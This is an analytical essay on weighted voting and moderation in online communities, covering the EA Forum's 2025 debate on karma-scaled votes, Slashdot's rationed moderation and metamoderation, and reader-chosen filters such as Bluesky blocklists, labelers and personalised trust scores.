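One alternative is to grant each power to members who have shown the skill it requires. Monica, a user of the question-and-answer site TopAnswers, describes a plan for separate "privilege tracks" at Codidact, another such site. Members whose edits are consistently accepted would gain the right to edit without review, but a high reputation alone would not let a member delete posts. TopAnswers ties voting power to reputation.

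Peer ratings may nevertheless be good enough where the community is already mostly right. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models members who rate each other using their own imperfect judgement, which amounts to counting how often the other person agrees with them. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time agrees 58 percent of the time with a voter who is right 90 percent of the time, and 52 percent of the time with one who is right 60 percent of the time. Weights based on those agreement rates still favour the better voter, by about 4 to 1 instead of the correct 5.4 to 1. But if the judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the worse voter gets more weight.

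*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It models voting weights that rise with competence but include random error, and finds that they can make almost any electorate that would otherwise tend to choose wrongly likely to choose correctly. This supports weighting votes by karma only if karma rises with competence.

Giving some users heavier votes can make ratings less accurate even when nobody abuses the extra weight. In *Perceptions and Truth*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) consider raters who each make an unbiased but imprecise estimate of someone's quality. If all the raters are equally precise, any unequal weighting makes the average less accurate, because it relies too much on a few people's errors. With ten raters, one of whom counts ten times as much as each of the others, the average is only about as reliable as an equally weighted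 average of 3.3 raters. Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that reputable users should get heavier votes only if they also judge more accurately.

### Errors in common

The formula also assumes that members make their mistakes independently. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives an expression for how many independent judges a correlated group is worth:

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Twenty judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 3.3.

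Established members of a forum probably make many of the same errors. They have read the same posts, learned the same norms and given each other much of their karma. Suppose five of them are each right 90 percent of the time but always vote alike. The formula gives them 11 points together, enough to outvote 27 opponents who are each right 60 percent of the time. Yet their five identical votes contain no more information than one vote, and six of those opponents should be able to outvote that. For groups like this, Shapley and Grofman suggest working out the group's joint verdict and weighting it as a single vote.

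Adding more experts may help less than adding different people. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models several types of forecaster, with errors that are more alike within a type than between types. The most accurate type should make up most of a small group, but most of a large group should be the type whose members' errors are least alike, even if another type is more accurate.

This doesn't automatically favour equal votes, because people who arrive from one angry link on another site also make the same mistakes as each other, and with equal votes they may outvote the regulars.

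### Is there a right answer?

*Are two better than one* notes that the jury theorem justifies broad participation when voters share an objective and differ only in their judgement of how to reach it. The case for optimal weights depends on the same condition. The condition often holds on Stack Overflow, since everybody wants code that works. But Stack Overflow (2026) moved away from its long-standing aim of a "single right answer" and on February 19 gave all users access to an experiment with questions about opinions and experience.

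Shapley and Grofman anticipate the objection that there may be no correct choice. They propose to count as correct whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. On a forum, the early votes then serve as a forecast of how the whole community would vote, and a member deserves a heavy vote if they are good at predicting that result. Someone who usually disagrees with the majority would deserve a light vote, however brilliant they are. The case for weighting also weakens as more votes come in. Once everybody has voted, the equal count is correct by definition, and weights can only move the score away from it.

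When members want different things from the site, such as more jokes or fewer, vote weights determine whose preferences prevail. Some defenders of weighted voting accept this. One EA Forum member argued that heavier votes let existing members preserve the site's culture when many newcomers arrive at once, since outsiders often don't understand why things work as they do. This argument concerns who should control the forum and doesn't depend on established members being right more often.

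### The 2025 debate on the EA Forum

On April 28, 2025, Howard asked EA Forum members in *Poll* (2025) whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. The poll was part of the forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025) and drew 43 comments. Members answered by placing themselves on a slider, and everyone could see each person's answer. The forum's team explained under Tremlett's announcement, *DIY debate week* (2025), that it had made such polls public in the hope that people would take their votes more seriously.

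Howard worried mainly that karma would reinforce itself and lead to groupthink, though he granted that scaled votes make fake accounts less useful. Toby Tremlett, who had announced the debate week, replied that scaled votes helped make moderating the forum sustainable. Tremlett agreed with most cases where members had voted a post below zero, and thought that people with high karma generally had good taste in posts. Neel Nanda also thought that the system selected well for quality, and guessed that it put dissenting opinions at only a slight disadvantage.

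The commenter titotal doubted that moderation needed this help. The forum had perhaps 10 posts and 30 comments a day, and volunteers moderated r/excel, a Reddit community about three times as active. Jason replied that the forum also had to cope with sudden scandals, which r/excel probably didn't.

Nick Laing supported scaled votes but wanted a smaller gap between a new user's strong vote of 2 and an experienced user's 8. In threads about animal welfare, Laing had seen a couple of heavy downvotes bury reasonable comments. Laing also linked to a fairly reasonable comment that would have had a negative score without Laing's own strong upvote.

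Jason gave an example of a few strong votes outweighing a majority. If three members cast strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 points and nine members cast normal upvotes of 2 points each, the comment ends at −6, although three quarters of the voters liked it. The nine could have used strong votes too, but they had no way of knowing that a minority was overriding them. Jason suggested that, when the site decides whether to hide a comment, it should count no more than a third of the votes on either side as strong. The downvotes would then count as 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would stand at +5.

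That rule alone would not protect a comment that divides the forum almost evenly. With five strong downvotes and four strong upvotes of 6 points each, the score is −6, and under Jason's cap it would still be −2. Jason therefore also wanted hiding to require clearly more downvoters than upvoters, as many assemblies require a supermajority to end a debate. Treating hiding differently from ranking seems sensible, since heavy votes could still move a comment down the page, but a few of them could no longer hide it.

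Bob Jacobs objected to the incentives that scaled votes create, because a downvote lowers the post and also takes voting power from its author. He reported that after an argument over a contentious subject, some of his older posts were downvoted too, and he lost voting power. Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that the forum's rules forbid retaliatory downvoting. Jacobs replied that nobody would notice it unless someone did it on a large scale, because even the administrators don't normally see who voted on what.

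Several members wanted to keep scaled votes but limit them. Michael Dickens suggested that a vote's weight stop growing once the voter reaches 1,000 karma, because he had seen that heavy users also upvote shallow and dramatic posts too readily. A cap fits the arithmetic above, in which a moderate weight brings most of the gain and does less damage when high-karma users vote badly. Denis wanted anyone whose strong vote carries a lot of weight to explain it in a comment.

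The poll's result matters less than these arguments because, as Jacobs noted, people the karma system had driven away were not there to vote. When Jason asked for evidence that heavily scaled votes hide the right posts more often than lightly scaled ones would, nobody in the thread produced any. Dukakis compared the forum with the EA community on Reddit, where all votes count the same and the discussion was "not great", but couldn't tell whether equal votes were the reason or whether fewer committed members posted there. Dukakis suggested running one section of the forum without voting as a control group. The forum could also recount its existing votes at one point each and ask readers whether they prefer the posts that rise or the ones that fall, without telling them which is which.

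## Slashdot: readers who take turns as moderators

Slashdot gave a changing group of readers, whom it called moderators, a few votes each to use within a few days. Karma helped decide who could vote, but each vote moved a comment by one point, whoever cast it. The site asked other readers to check how the moderators had used their votes.

### From deletion to mass moderation

When Rob Malda and Jeff Bates started Slashdot in 1997, the comments under a story formed a plain chronological list, and readers could sign them with any name, including Malda's. Malda had to remove abusive comments by hand, and in January 1998 he warned readers that he would take the comments feature away if they kept abusing it. *The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013) describes the moderation system that followed as a series of improvised answers to such problems. User accounts came first, in the summer of 1998,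 largely because of spam and scripts that flooded the forum.

In September 1998 Malda invited about 25 regular contributors to add a point to good comments or subtract one from bad ones. He also wrote code that added up the scores of each author's comments, with no particular use in mind. By March 1999 the 25 could no longer keep up, and he used these totals to choose 400 more people. He called the total "alignment", after a role-playing game, and later renamed it karma.

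| Stage | Who judged comments | Power of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 1998 | The site's authors | Could delete any comment |
| From September 1998 | About 25 chosen readers | Hundreds of points |
| From March 1999 | About 400 more | Dozens of points |
| By September 1999 | Most regular readers, in turn | Five points |

Malda reduced each moderator's power as the group grew because he could no longer watch everyone. In *Slashdot Moderation*, written under his username, CmdrTaco (1999), he recalled that 25 people had been "easy to keep an eye on". Several dozen of the 400 abused their new powers almost at once and lost them. He concluded that he had to stop "a single rogue from spoiling it for everyone", especially since he planned to add many more people, whom he would know even less well.

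In a March 1999 post on Slashdot, Malda barred moderators from rating their own comments or rating the same comment twice in a row. He also limited scores to between −1 and 5, partly so that other moderators could easily raise a comment that someone had rated down unfairly. Without a lower limit, a group could push an unpopular comment's score so low that a few sympathetic moderators could not raise it again.

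One reader replied that people who write well don't always judge well. The reader also worried that if the first moderators rewarded only supporters of the Linux operating system, those supporters would become the next moderators and reward others like themselves. The final system reduced this risk because readers no longer needed an outstanding record to qualify.

### Five points and three days

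By September 1999, a reader had to meet five conditions to be eligible to moderate. They had to log in, be willing to serve and have karma of at least zero. Their account could not be among the newest few thousand, which stopped people from getting votes quickly by opening new accounts and gave newcomers some weeks to learn how the site worked. They also had to read the site about as often as the average user, which excluded both people who reloaded it obsessively and those who had dropped in for one article.

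Every 30 minutes, the software counted the new comments and gave tokens to a proportionate number of eligible readers. Anyone who collected enough tokens became a moderator and received five points. The number of available votes therefore grew with the number of comments, and readers could not predict when their turn would come.

Each rating used up one of the moderator's points. The moderator chose a label from a list, and the software raised the comment's score by one for labels such as "Insightful" or "Informative" and lowered it by one for labels such as "Troll" or "Offtopic". Malda hoped that having to give a reason would make moderators think. The labels also let him treat some praise differently. By 2003 a "Funny" rating still raised a comment's score but no longer raised its author's karma.

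Two other labels, "Overrated" and "Underrated", let moderators move a comment's score towards the total they thought it should have, a practice that LessWrong's members later argued about. Slashdot's explanation for the labels was that several moderators might see a joke at nearly the same time and together raise its score higher than any of them intended.

Moderators complained that five points were too few. In answers that Slashdot published between 2000 and 2003, Malda considered giving them unlimited votes on five stories instead. He rejected the idea because one bad moderator could then ruin all five discussions, and he would rather leave a hundred comments unrated than have them rated badly.

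Unused points expired after three days. Malda reasoned that people would otherwise save them for a subject they had strong opinions about and try to sway the discussion. He thought even three days might be too long. When points expired, the software could give new ones to somebody else.

Moderators could not rate comments and post in the same discussion. This controversial rule kept people from voting down those they were arguing with. Moderators who posted after rating did not get their points back. Otherwise, someone could have used five points, waited until the discussion died down, posted a comment to recover them, and repeated this indefinitely.

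Registered users' comments usually started at 1 and anonymous comments at 0. Very low karma reduced a registered user's starting score to 0 or −1, while high karma raised it to 2. Malda regarded the extra point for high karma as a way for authors to moderate their own comments, and metamoderators, who checked other ratings, could not check this one. From early 2003 the software therefore removed the extra point once moderators had rated such a comment down twice, so the comment fell from 2 to −1 instead of 0. Slashdot also capped karma so that nobody could build up so much that later downvotes made no difference.

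Unlike readers, the paid editors still had unlimited points. They used these mostly against floods of junk, because dozens of comments from one person could use up several readers' allowances, while an editor could deal with them in seconds.

### Metamoderation

In September 1999 Slashdot added metamoderation, in which members judge whether other members' ratings were fair. *Smalltalk & Squeak featured on Slashdot* (Michael, 2001) quoted the page that showed readers ten random ratings from the previous few weeks. For each rating, the metamoderator saw the comment and the moderator's label, and could open the surrounding discussion.

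Nearly any established user could metamoderate. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* requires an account to be among the oldest 92.5 percent. It also tells metamoderators not to quibble over labels. Someone who would have chosen "Informative" instead of "Insightful" should still call the rating fair, because both add a point.

These verdicts affected the moderator's karma and so the chance of receiving points again. O'Reilly's *Comment Moderation*, on the software behind the site, describes the aim as distributing power widely while concentrating it among people who use it in socially desirable ways. Slashdot also watched for abuse by metamoderators and ignored those whose judgments were too lopsided, such as those who called everything unfair.

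Because the software chose the ratings at random, members could not easily use metamoderation to defend a friend or punish an opponent. But a verdict of "unfair" did not restore the comment's score. Another moderator had to do that, and if the rating was already weeks old, hardly anyone was still reading the discussion.

### How rationing changes a vote

Malda points out in *Designing Community Jury Duty* that courts don't let jurors select their cases, while almost every moderation system lets moderators choose what to judge. Slashdot's moderators could not choose when to serve, but during their three days they could choose which discussions to read and which comments to rate. Metamoderators were more like jurors because they received a random selection.

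Under open voting, the people who visit most often or care most about a subject can cast most of the votes. On Slashdot, these readers had hardly any more influence than others. Over two months in 2003, nobody outside the paid staff rated more than 164 comments, whereas Stack Overflow's limit of 30 votes a day would have allowed about 1,800. A crowd that followed a link from an angry post elsewhere could not change the scores much either, because few of its members would have had moderator points.

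Rationing also means that each vote a moderator uses leaves fewer for other comments. A member with unlimited votes can upvote every joke they find funny, but a moderator who uses one of five points on a joke has only four left for everything else. This makes the absence of a vote even harder to interpret, since a moderator who passed over a comment may have thought its score was right or may have been saving the last point for something better.

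The main disadvantage is that votes are scarce. In the summer of 2003, Slashdot comments received an average of about 0.6 ratings each. At that rate, a discussion with the median number of comments, 257, would have received about 154 ratings, the full allowance of about 31 moderators. Scores were also capped at 5, so a comment that four moderators liked could end with the same score as one that forty liked.

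Malda recalls that some moderators looked into an author's posting history, while others rushed through their points. In hindsight, he would have liked to show moderators more about an author than karma, such as whether the author mostly wrote about encryption or had suddenly started posting far more than usual.

### Two months of logs

Lampe and Resnick analysed Slashdot's logs from May 31 to July 30, 2003, to find out how well the system worked, and discussed early findings with three Slashdot editors. The 489,948 comments received 293,608 ratings from 24,069 people, half of whom gave seven or fewer. In the same period, 18,799 people cast 1,576,937 metamoderation verdicts, more than five times the number of ratings.

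Moderators rated only 28 percent of comments, and nearly half of those got just one rating, so only about 15 percent of comments were rated more than once. Moderators followed the site's advice to concentrate on promoting good comments, and 79 percent of their ratings were positive. About 26 percent of comments finished with a score of −1 or 0, and about 7 percent with a score of 4 or 5.

Members largely agreed on how comments should be rated. Of the rated comments, 65 percent received only positive ratings, 20 percent only negative ones and 15 percent both. Metamoderators agreed with the rating in 92 percent of their verdicts, with 94 percent agreement for positive ratings and 77 percent for negative ones. Only 453 moderators, about 2 percent, had more verdicts against them than for them.

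Slow moderation was a bigger problem. Comments that reached +4 took a median of 148 minutes to get there, and more than 40 percent of them took longer than 174 minutes, by which time the typical conversation was half over. Moderators pushed bad comments down to 0 or −1 faster, in a median of 28 minutes, partly because an ordinary registered user's comment needed three upvotes to reach +4 but only one downvote to reach 0.

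Moderators also failed to correct most mistakes. Lampe and Resnick counted a rating as unfair if at least two thirds of its metamoderators disagreed with it, and as reversed if a later moderator rated the same comment in the other direction. Moderators reversed 34 percent of unfair positive ratings and 40 percent of unfair negative ones. These figures may overstate how often moderators deliberately corrected errors, because a later moderator may have liked the comment without noticing the earlier downvote.

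A comment's chances depended heavily on when its author posted it:

| Place in the discussion | Share that received a rating | Median wait for first rating | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 59% | 22 minutes | 1.77 |
| Middle three fifths | 25% | 79 minutes | 1.46 |
| Last fifth | 7% | 288 minutes | 1.24 |

Moderators rated 48 percent of comments that opened a new thread, but only 22 percent of replies. They also took longer to reach replies, typically 120 minutes compared with 46 for comments that opened a thread.

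Lampe and Resnick tested whether late comments and replies scored lower simply because they were worse. They controlled for a comment's length, its starting score, its author's karma, and whether it opened a thread. An early comment still finished 0.42 points above a similar one from the middle of the discussion, and a late one finished 0.27 points below. But their model explained only about half the variation in final scores, and it did not measure whether a comment added anything new, which is harder to do late in a discussion.

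### Agreement is not accuracy

The 92 percent agreement rate shows that moderators and metamoderators broadly agreed on what was fair, but not that comments received the right scores. Both groups were volunteers from the same site, and two thirds of the metamoderators also wrote comments there. If both groups misjudged a comment in the same way, the metamoderators would have rated its moderation as fair.

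The procedure also made agreement easy. Metamoderators saw the moderator's decision before giving their own, and they judged only whether it was fair, a lower standard than whether they would have done the same. They never judged a moderator's failure to rate a good comment, although most comments went unrated. Moderators whose ratings were often judged unfair could lose their eligibility, so the high agreement rate partly reflects the removal of people who disagreed with the majority.

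Lampe and Resnick acknowledged that they had not tested accuracy directly. They suggested asking randomly chosen Slashdot users what scores a sample of comments should have, then comparing the answers with the actual scores. Records of what moderators had read would also help show whether a comment was neglected because no moderator saw it or because earlier ratings influenced those who did.

Two sets of figures in the study don't support the text around them. Lampe and Resnick write that comments with higher starting scores received their first rating sooner, and take this as a sign that moderators neglected low-scoring ones. But their table, unless it contains an error, shows the opposite: the median wait was 37 minutes for comments starting at −1, 45 at 0, 86 at 1 and 108 at 2.

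Other results are therefore needed to show that moderators neglected low-scoring comments. Moderators rated only 9 percent of comments that started at −1, against 30 percent of those that started at 2. They also reversed 25 percent of unfair negative ratings when the comment stood at −1, but 57 percent when it stood at 4. The second result is better evidence because it concerns comments that metamoderators thought had been rated too harshly, whatever their score.

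The other problem is that the reversal rates are inconsistent. Moderators supposedly reversed 40 percent of unfair negative ratings overall, but only 33 percent on early comments, 19 percent on middle ones and 12 percent on late ones. The overall rate can't be higher than all three of these. The decline over time is plausible, since fewer moderators were still reading, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The main findings about speed and late comments don't depend on either set of figures.

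The study also did not compare rationed moderation with open voting, so it can't show whether rationing made scores better or worse. Lampe, Zube and colleagues returned to Slashdot in *Crowdsourcing civility* (2014), using its political forum as a comparison group. They found that users came closer to agreeing on which comments deserved a rating and whether it should be up or down, and concluded that such a system can support lively, civil, large-scale debate. That is encouraging for a subject on which people start out divided, but both groups in the comparison were on Slashdot.

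### Four goals in tension

Lampe and Resnick concluded that speed, accuracy, limited individual influence and low effort work against one another. An example shows the conflict among the first three. Suppose half of all moderators would upvote a good comment, one in ten would upvote a mediocre one, and nobody votes either down. If a single upvote were enough to put a comment on the default page, the good one would get there after two moderators had read it, on average. But the mediocre one would have a 65 percent chance of getting there after ten had read it.

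If a comment needs three upvotes, as an ordinary reply did on Slashdot, no moderator can promote it alone. The mediocre comment's chance of promotion falls to 7 percent, but the good one has to wait for six moderators on average instead of two. That may take minutes in a busy discussion, and may never happen late at night or deep in a thread.

Asking moderators to do more work would ease the conflict. Lampe and Resnick proposed a special view of each discussion that would highlight new comments and those with recent ratings, even if their scores would normally hide them. Once enough moderators had seen a comment and left it alone, the software would treat its score as correct and stop highlighting it. Good comments would surface sooner without any moderator's vote counting for more, and moderators would get more chances to correct mistakes.

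Moderators would, however, have to look at comments they would otherwise have skipped, many of them bad. The proposal also assumes that moderators who leave a comment's score unchanged agree with it, which is doubtful when each moderator has only five points. Slashdot could have solved that problem by adding a button for "the score is right" that didn't use up a point, though this would have required one more click per comment.

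## Filters that each reader chooses

Slashdot's moderators scored comments, and each reader chose which scores to hide, so two people could see different comments in the same discussion. Many sites now divide the work this way, though some leave more of the judging to the reader than others.

| Filter | What other people supply | What the reader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore list | Nothing | Which authors or subjects to hide |
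| Threshold | A score for each comment | The lowest score to show |
| Bonus or penalty | Scores and labels | How many points to add or subtract, and for what |
| Subscription to labels | Labels on posts and accounts | Whose labels to use, and what each one does |
| Subscription to a feed | A ready-made selection | Which feed to open |
| Personal trust score | Their own upvotes | Whom to upvote |

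### Ignore lists, thresholds and bonuses

On Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began in 1980, readers kept "kill files" of authors and subjects, and their own software skipped any message that matched. Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, calls this muting. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) explains that a muted account disappears from the reader's feeds and notifications but stays visible to everyone else, and its owner doesn't find out. Blocking goes further and stops the two accounts from replying to or mentioning each other.

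Unlike an ignore list, a threshold can hide a stranger's first bad post, because it relies on people who have already read the post. But changing the threshold only changes where the same list is cut off. In the earlier example, sixty members upvoted one set of ten comments and forty upvoted another. At a threshold of 50, a reader sees only the larger group's comments. At 40, the reader sees all twenty, with the larger group's on top. No threshold shows only the ten comments that the smaller group liked.

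Bonuses and penalties can change the order of comments as well as how many appear. Slashdot's *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc* describes settings that raise the scores of comments other people have rated "Insightful" or lower the scores of anonymous ones. Suppose a reader with a threshold of 4 adds two points for "Insightful" and subtracts one for anonymity. That reader will see an insightful comment scored 2 but not an anonymous one scored 4. A commenter's own page still shows the "natural" score, so commenters sometimes wondered why one comment had two scores.

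### Subscribing to other people's judgement

Few people want to maintain such settings by hand, and Bluesky lets them use someone else's. Since September 2023, any user has been able to publish a blocklist. Subscribers automatically block every account on it, including accounts its owner adds later.

In *Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026), Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues examined a snapshot of 34 million Bluesky users from April 2025. About 12.6 percent had blocked someone individually, but only 2.52 percent subscribed to a blocklist, and 0.043 percent had created one that anybody used. The 100 most popular lists, run by 79 people, covered 66.3 percent of subscribers. The largest had 379,036 subscribers, and its owner could block an account for all of them by adding one name. That is much more influence than a LessWrong user has with the site's heaviest vote, which is worth 16 points.

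List owners make mistakes. Nearly a third of the accounts on blocklists had never posted anything, yet some of these were on lists meant to stop spam. Subscribers are unlikely to notice that an account was listed by mistake if they never see it.

Labels give the reader more control than blocklists do. Bluesky lets anyone run a "labeler", a service that attaches labels such as "Satire", "Politics" or "Rude" to posts and accounts. For each label, a subscriber chooses whether the app hides the post, shows a warning or ignores the label. Subscriptions aren't public, but the servers that deliver the posts can infer them. By April 2025 there were 307 active labelers, and independent ones had issued 34.5 million labels, nearly three times as many as Bluesky itself had.

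A reader's filter can only act on labels that exist. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found that Bluesky's own service labelled pornography in a median of 7.1 seconds but took a median of 8.4 days to label a post as rude. By then, most of the people who wanted to avoid rude posts would already have read it. The researchers agreed with about 84 percent of the labels they checked, but when they judged 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had.

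Readers can also subscribe to custom feeds, which select posts instead of hiding them. Each time a reader opens one, Bluesky sends the reader's identifier to the feed's operator, whose software returns a ranked list of posts (*Paper Skygest*, 2026). Some operators have invented their own voting rules. One built feeds that include a post as soon as a single user replies to it with a particular keyword.

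In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 of these feeds in January 2026. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned or viewed a feed, so they used likes as a substitute for subscriptions. More than 39,000 feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of 3, and only 121 had more than 1,000. The feeds had 1.3 million likes in total. Even if each like had come from a different account, only about 4 percent of the 33 million accounts in the data would have liked a feed, though some people presumably use feeds without liking them.

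Most feeds just collect posts that contain chosen words. They let readers choose a subject but do little to separate good posts on it from bad ones. Operators who want to do better lack the detailed data that Bluesky has on how readers respond, and most of them work unpaid.

### Who sets the default

A 2007 study of Slashdot found that nearly half of registered users never changed the default filter settings. The researchers suggested that, to many people, the likely benefit of trying out settings doesn't seem worth the effort. Among users who did change the defaults, more than three times as many used ratings to filter or sort comments as turned the ratings off, which is good evidence that people who thought about their settings found the ratings useful.

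Some of those readers may have been content with the defaults, and others may never have noticed the controls. Either way, whoever set the defaults chose what these readers saw, and so made most of the collective choice. Even readers who changed something usually had to choose among options that someone else had designed. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) makes the same criticism of newer systems, including Bluesky, where readers pick from preset categories and cut-offs.

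Bluesky's experience shows how much a default can change what people see, even if they never adjust a setting. In October 2025 it began using software to identify replies that were toxic, spammy, off topic or in bad faith. It put toxic replies behind an extra click unless the reader followed their author. Bluesky (2026) reports that daily complaints about antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79 percent. The fall doesn't show that people wrote fewer nasty replies, since readers can't report replies they never open.

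The default also depends on the app, so a reader who switches apps gets a different default without choosing any filter. Bluesky's own labeler covers everyone who uses the Bluesky app, while other labelers reach only those who subscribe. Blacksky, a community that runs a moderation service to protect Black users, asks people on Bluesky to subscribe to the service but builds it into its own web app.

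The 2007 study proposed helping readers who don't adjust their filters by drawing on the choices of those who do. A site could offer a few ready-made settings based on the preferences of different groups, or base each discussion's threshold partly on what its earlier readers had chosen. Earlier readers' choices predicted what later readers would want far better than the number of comments or their ratings did.

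Choosing a shared threshold is still a collective decision, but it is unusually easy. Suppose five readers want thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and each prefers thresholds closer to their ideal. The median, 2, would beat any other threshold in a majority vote. It beats 1, for instance, with the votes of the readers who want 2, 4 and 5. Nobody gains by exaggerating either. The reader who wants 5, for example, is already above the median and can't raise it by asking for more. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that voters may have any preferences, while these readers all rank thresholds by distance from their ideal.

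### Trust that starts from the reader

A reader who wants to choose whose judgments count, and not just change the cut-off, needs scores that depend on who is reading. *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks* (2009) distinguishes global scores, which give a person the same rating for everybody, from local scores, which estimate how much one person should trust another. Karma is a global score. *EigenKarma* proposes replacing it with a local score based on a trust graph, a network whose links record which members have endorsed which others.

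Each upvote creates or strengthens a link from the voter to the author. Trust spreads along these links, so a reader also trusts, a little less, the people those authors have upvoted. One commenter understood the method as essentially PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, with upvotes in place of hyperlinks. PageRank models someone who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. *Web3Recommend* (2023) explains that in the personalised version, this random walk starts from one chosen point and every jump returns there. For a forum, that point is the reader.

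Suppose Ana has upvoted only Ben, twice, and Ben has upvoted only Dan, twice. Dan has upvoted Cleo three times and Ana once, and Cleo has never voted. Each person passes on 85 percent of the trust they receive, a typical figure for such methods, and divides it in proportion to their upvotes. If Ana starts with a trust of 1, her scores are:

- Ben: 1 × 0.85 = 0.85
- Dan: 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72
- Cleo: 0.72 × 0.85 × ¾ = 0.46

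The calculation leaves out trust that returns to the reader, which would raise all of that reader's scores by the same proportion. Starting from Dan instead gives a different result:

| Whose scores | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | – | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Dan's | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.64 | – |
| Ordinary karma, for everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Ana's ranking puts Ben first and Cleo last, while Dan's puts Cleo first and Ben last. Ordinary karma would put Cleo first for everyone. A stranger with a million upvotes from accounts outside this network would score zero for both Ana and Dan. Cleo, who has never upvoted anyone, has no personal ranking, so the site would have to give her a default one.

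Personal scores can also reveal how people voted. If a new member upvotes only Dan, that member's scores for Cleo and Ana are in a ratio of three to one, the same ratio in which Dan divided his upvotes.

Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that one weakness of using upvotes as a sign of trust is that people who write good posts may still upvote silly ones. EigenKarma's developers experimented with different kinds of upvote, so that members could show what they trusted an author to do well, but weren't sure whether this would be too complicated.

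The other weakness is that the method favours people who post a lot. A reader who upvotes 20 of one author's 200 posts and all 5 of another's would give the first author four times as much trust. Using the share of upvoted posts would fix this example, but would treat 5 out of 5 the same as 50 out of 50. The Wilson bound, which some sites use to rank comments, avoids both problems. It gives 0.07 for 20 out of 200, 0.57 for 5 out of 5 and 0.93 for 50 out of 50. To calculate it, the site would need to know which posts the reader had seen.

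An older design avoids both problems by asking members directly whom they trust. In Levien's (2002) *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO*, members certify people they trust and, separately, make claims such as "this song is 7 out of 10". A member who has made a claim has a confidence of 1 in it. Everyone else's confidence is the average among the people they have certified, multiplied by 0.85, and the software repeats the calculation about 100 times until the numbers settle. A prolific member therefore counts no more than a quiet one. Advogato, a site for free-software developers, began using this design in July 2002. The design's disadvantages are that members have to do extra work and that the site must compute a separate score for every pair of member and claim, which comes to 10 million scores for 10,000 members and 1,000 claims.

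Volunteers built a working version of EigenKarma in early 2023 and tried it in a few communities, but they later largely abandoned it.

### Does anyone still have to agree?

Filters like these seem to make a collective decision unnecessary. Arrow's theorem and the theorems about strategic voting apply to groups that must accept one outcome. If each reader has a separate page, each can be a dictator over that page without affecting anyone else's. The sixty members get their ten comments and the forty get theirs, so nobody has to decide how to divide the places.

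Personal filters may also encourage people to vote honestly. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that an upvote in an ordinary karma system promotes a post to everyone. Under EigenKarma, careless upvotes mostly worsen the voter's own feed and the feeds of people who chose to trust that voter.

The argument works for a decision that affects only the reader, such as whether Ana sees a joke. But a filter can only select from what the site still carries. AT Protocol's *Labels*, the documentation for the system underneath Bluesky, describes moderation as a stack, with takedowns for the whole network first, then labels, then each user's mutes and blocks. Bluesky took down about 2.4 million posts, accounts and other items in 2025, and no reader's settings could bring them back. Threshold filters also count everyone's votes, so someone Ana has put in her kill file can still downvote a comment below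 her threshold.

People who behave badly can also go on harming readers who haven't hidden them. liw (2016) made this complaint in *Reminder* about the comment filter on LWN, a Linux news site. Even if a thousand readers ignore someone, many others will still see the bad behavior. Newcomers are especially exposed because they don't yet know whom to ignore. Readers who hide an author may also still see other people's angry replies.

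Another reader, lsl, answered that such filters leave control with the readers, who are the people they affect. That is a good reply for posts that are merely annoying, but not for posts that drive other members away or spread someone's home address. Others in the thread suggested pooling the ignore lists. A reader could choose to hide anyone whom many others had blocked, which leaves the decision with the reader. Alternatively, the site could hide such a person's comments from everybody, but this turns blocking into a vote, and the site then has to decide how many blocks are enough and how to stop groups from organising them.

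Evidence from Bluesky suggests that private blocking doesn't restrain the people it targets. Sokoto and colleagues found that heavily blocked users tended to post more and gain followers over the next four weeks. The blocks may not have caused this, since someone who suddenly attracts attention will gain both blocks and followers. Blocks may still help moderators, because users had already blocked 61.5 percent of the accounts that Bluesky eventually took down.

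Two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, found no sign that people who see less abuse also write less of it, an effect that would have benefited everyone else. In the second trial, software hid posts and comments above a toxicity cut-off from 50,000 people and left another 50,000 unfiltered. According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), filtering reduced how much offensive content people saw but had no detectable effect on their behaviour. Nextdoor set this filter itself, so people who choose their own might respond differently.

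Filtering also reduces the number of votes that hidden comments get, because people can't rate what they don't see. If every Slashdot moderator had set a threshold of 2, a comment that started at 1 could never have risen. Readers with high thresholds depend on others who are willing to read everything. If only 50 of 1,000 readers read everything, those 50 decide what reaches the other 950, and they may have unusual tastes or an unusual amount of free time.

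A site can reduce this problem by showing some hidden comments to a random sample of readers and asking them to vote. Losing some votes may also do no harm. If people who dislike jokes hide them, the remaining votes show which jokes are good by the standards of people who enjoy them. For factual claims, losing votes is a drawback, because the people who have hidden a subject may include those who would have spotted an error.

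The remaining objection is that members lose a common view of the discussion. With public karma, everyone can see what the community is paying attention to, and everyone knows that others can see it too. One LessWrong member thought EigenKarma would destroy this common knowledge. Others feared that people would upvote whatever they agreed with and gradually see nothing else.

Bluesky's data are only partly reassuring about this. Blocks affect just 0.82 percent of existing follow relationships, mostly because people block accounts they never followed. But this figure excludes connections that would have formed later without the blocks, and Sokoto and colleagues still see signs of segregation and echo chambers.

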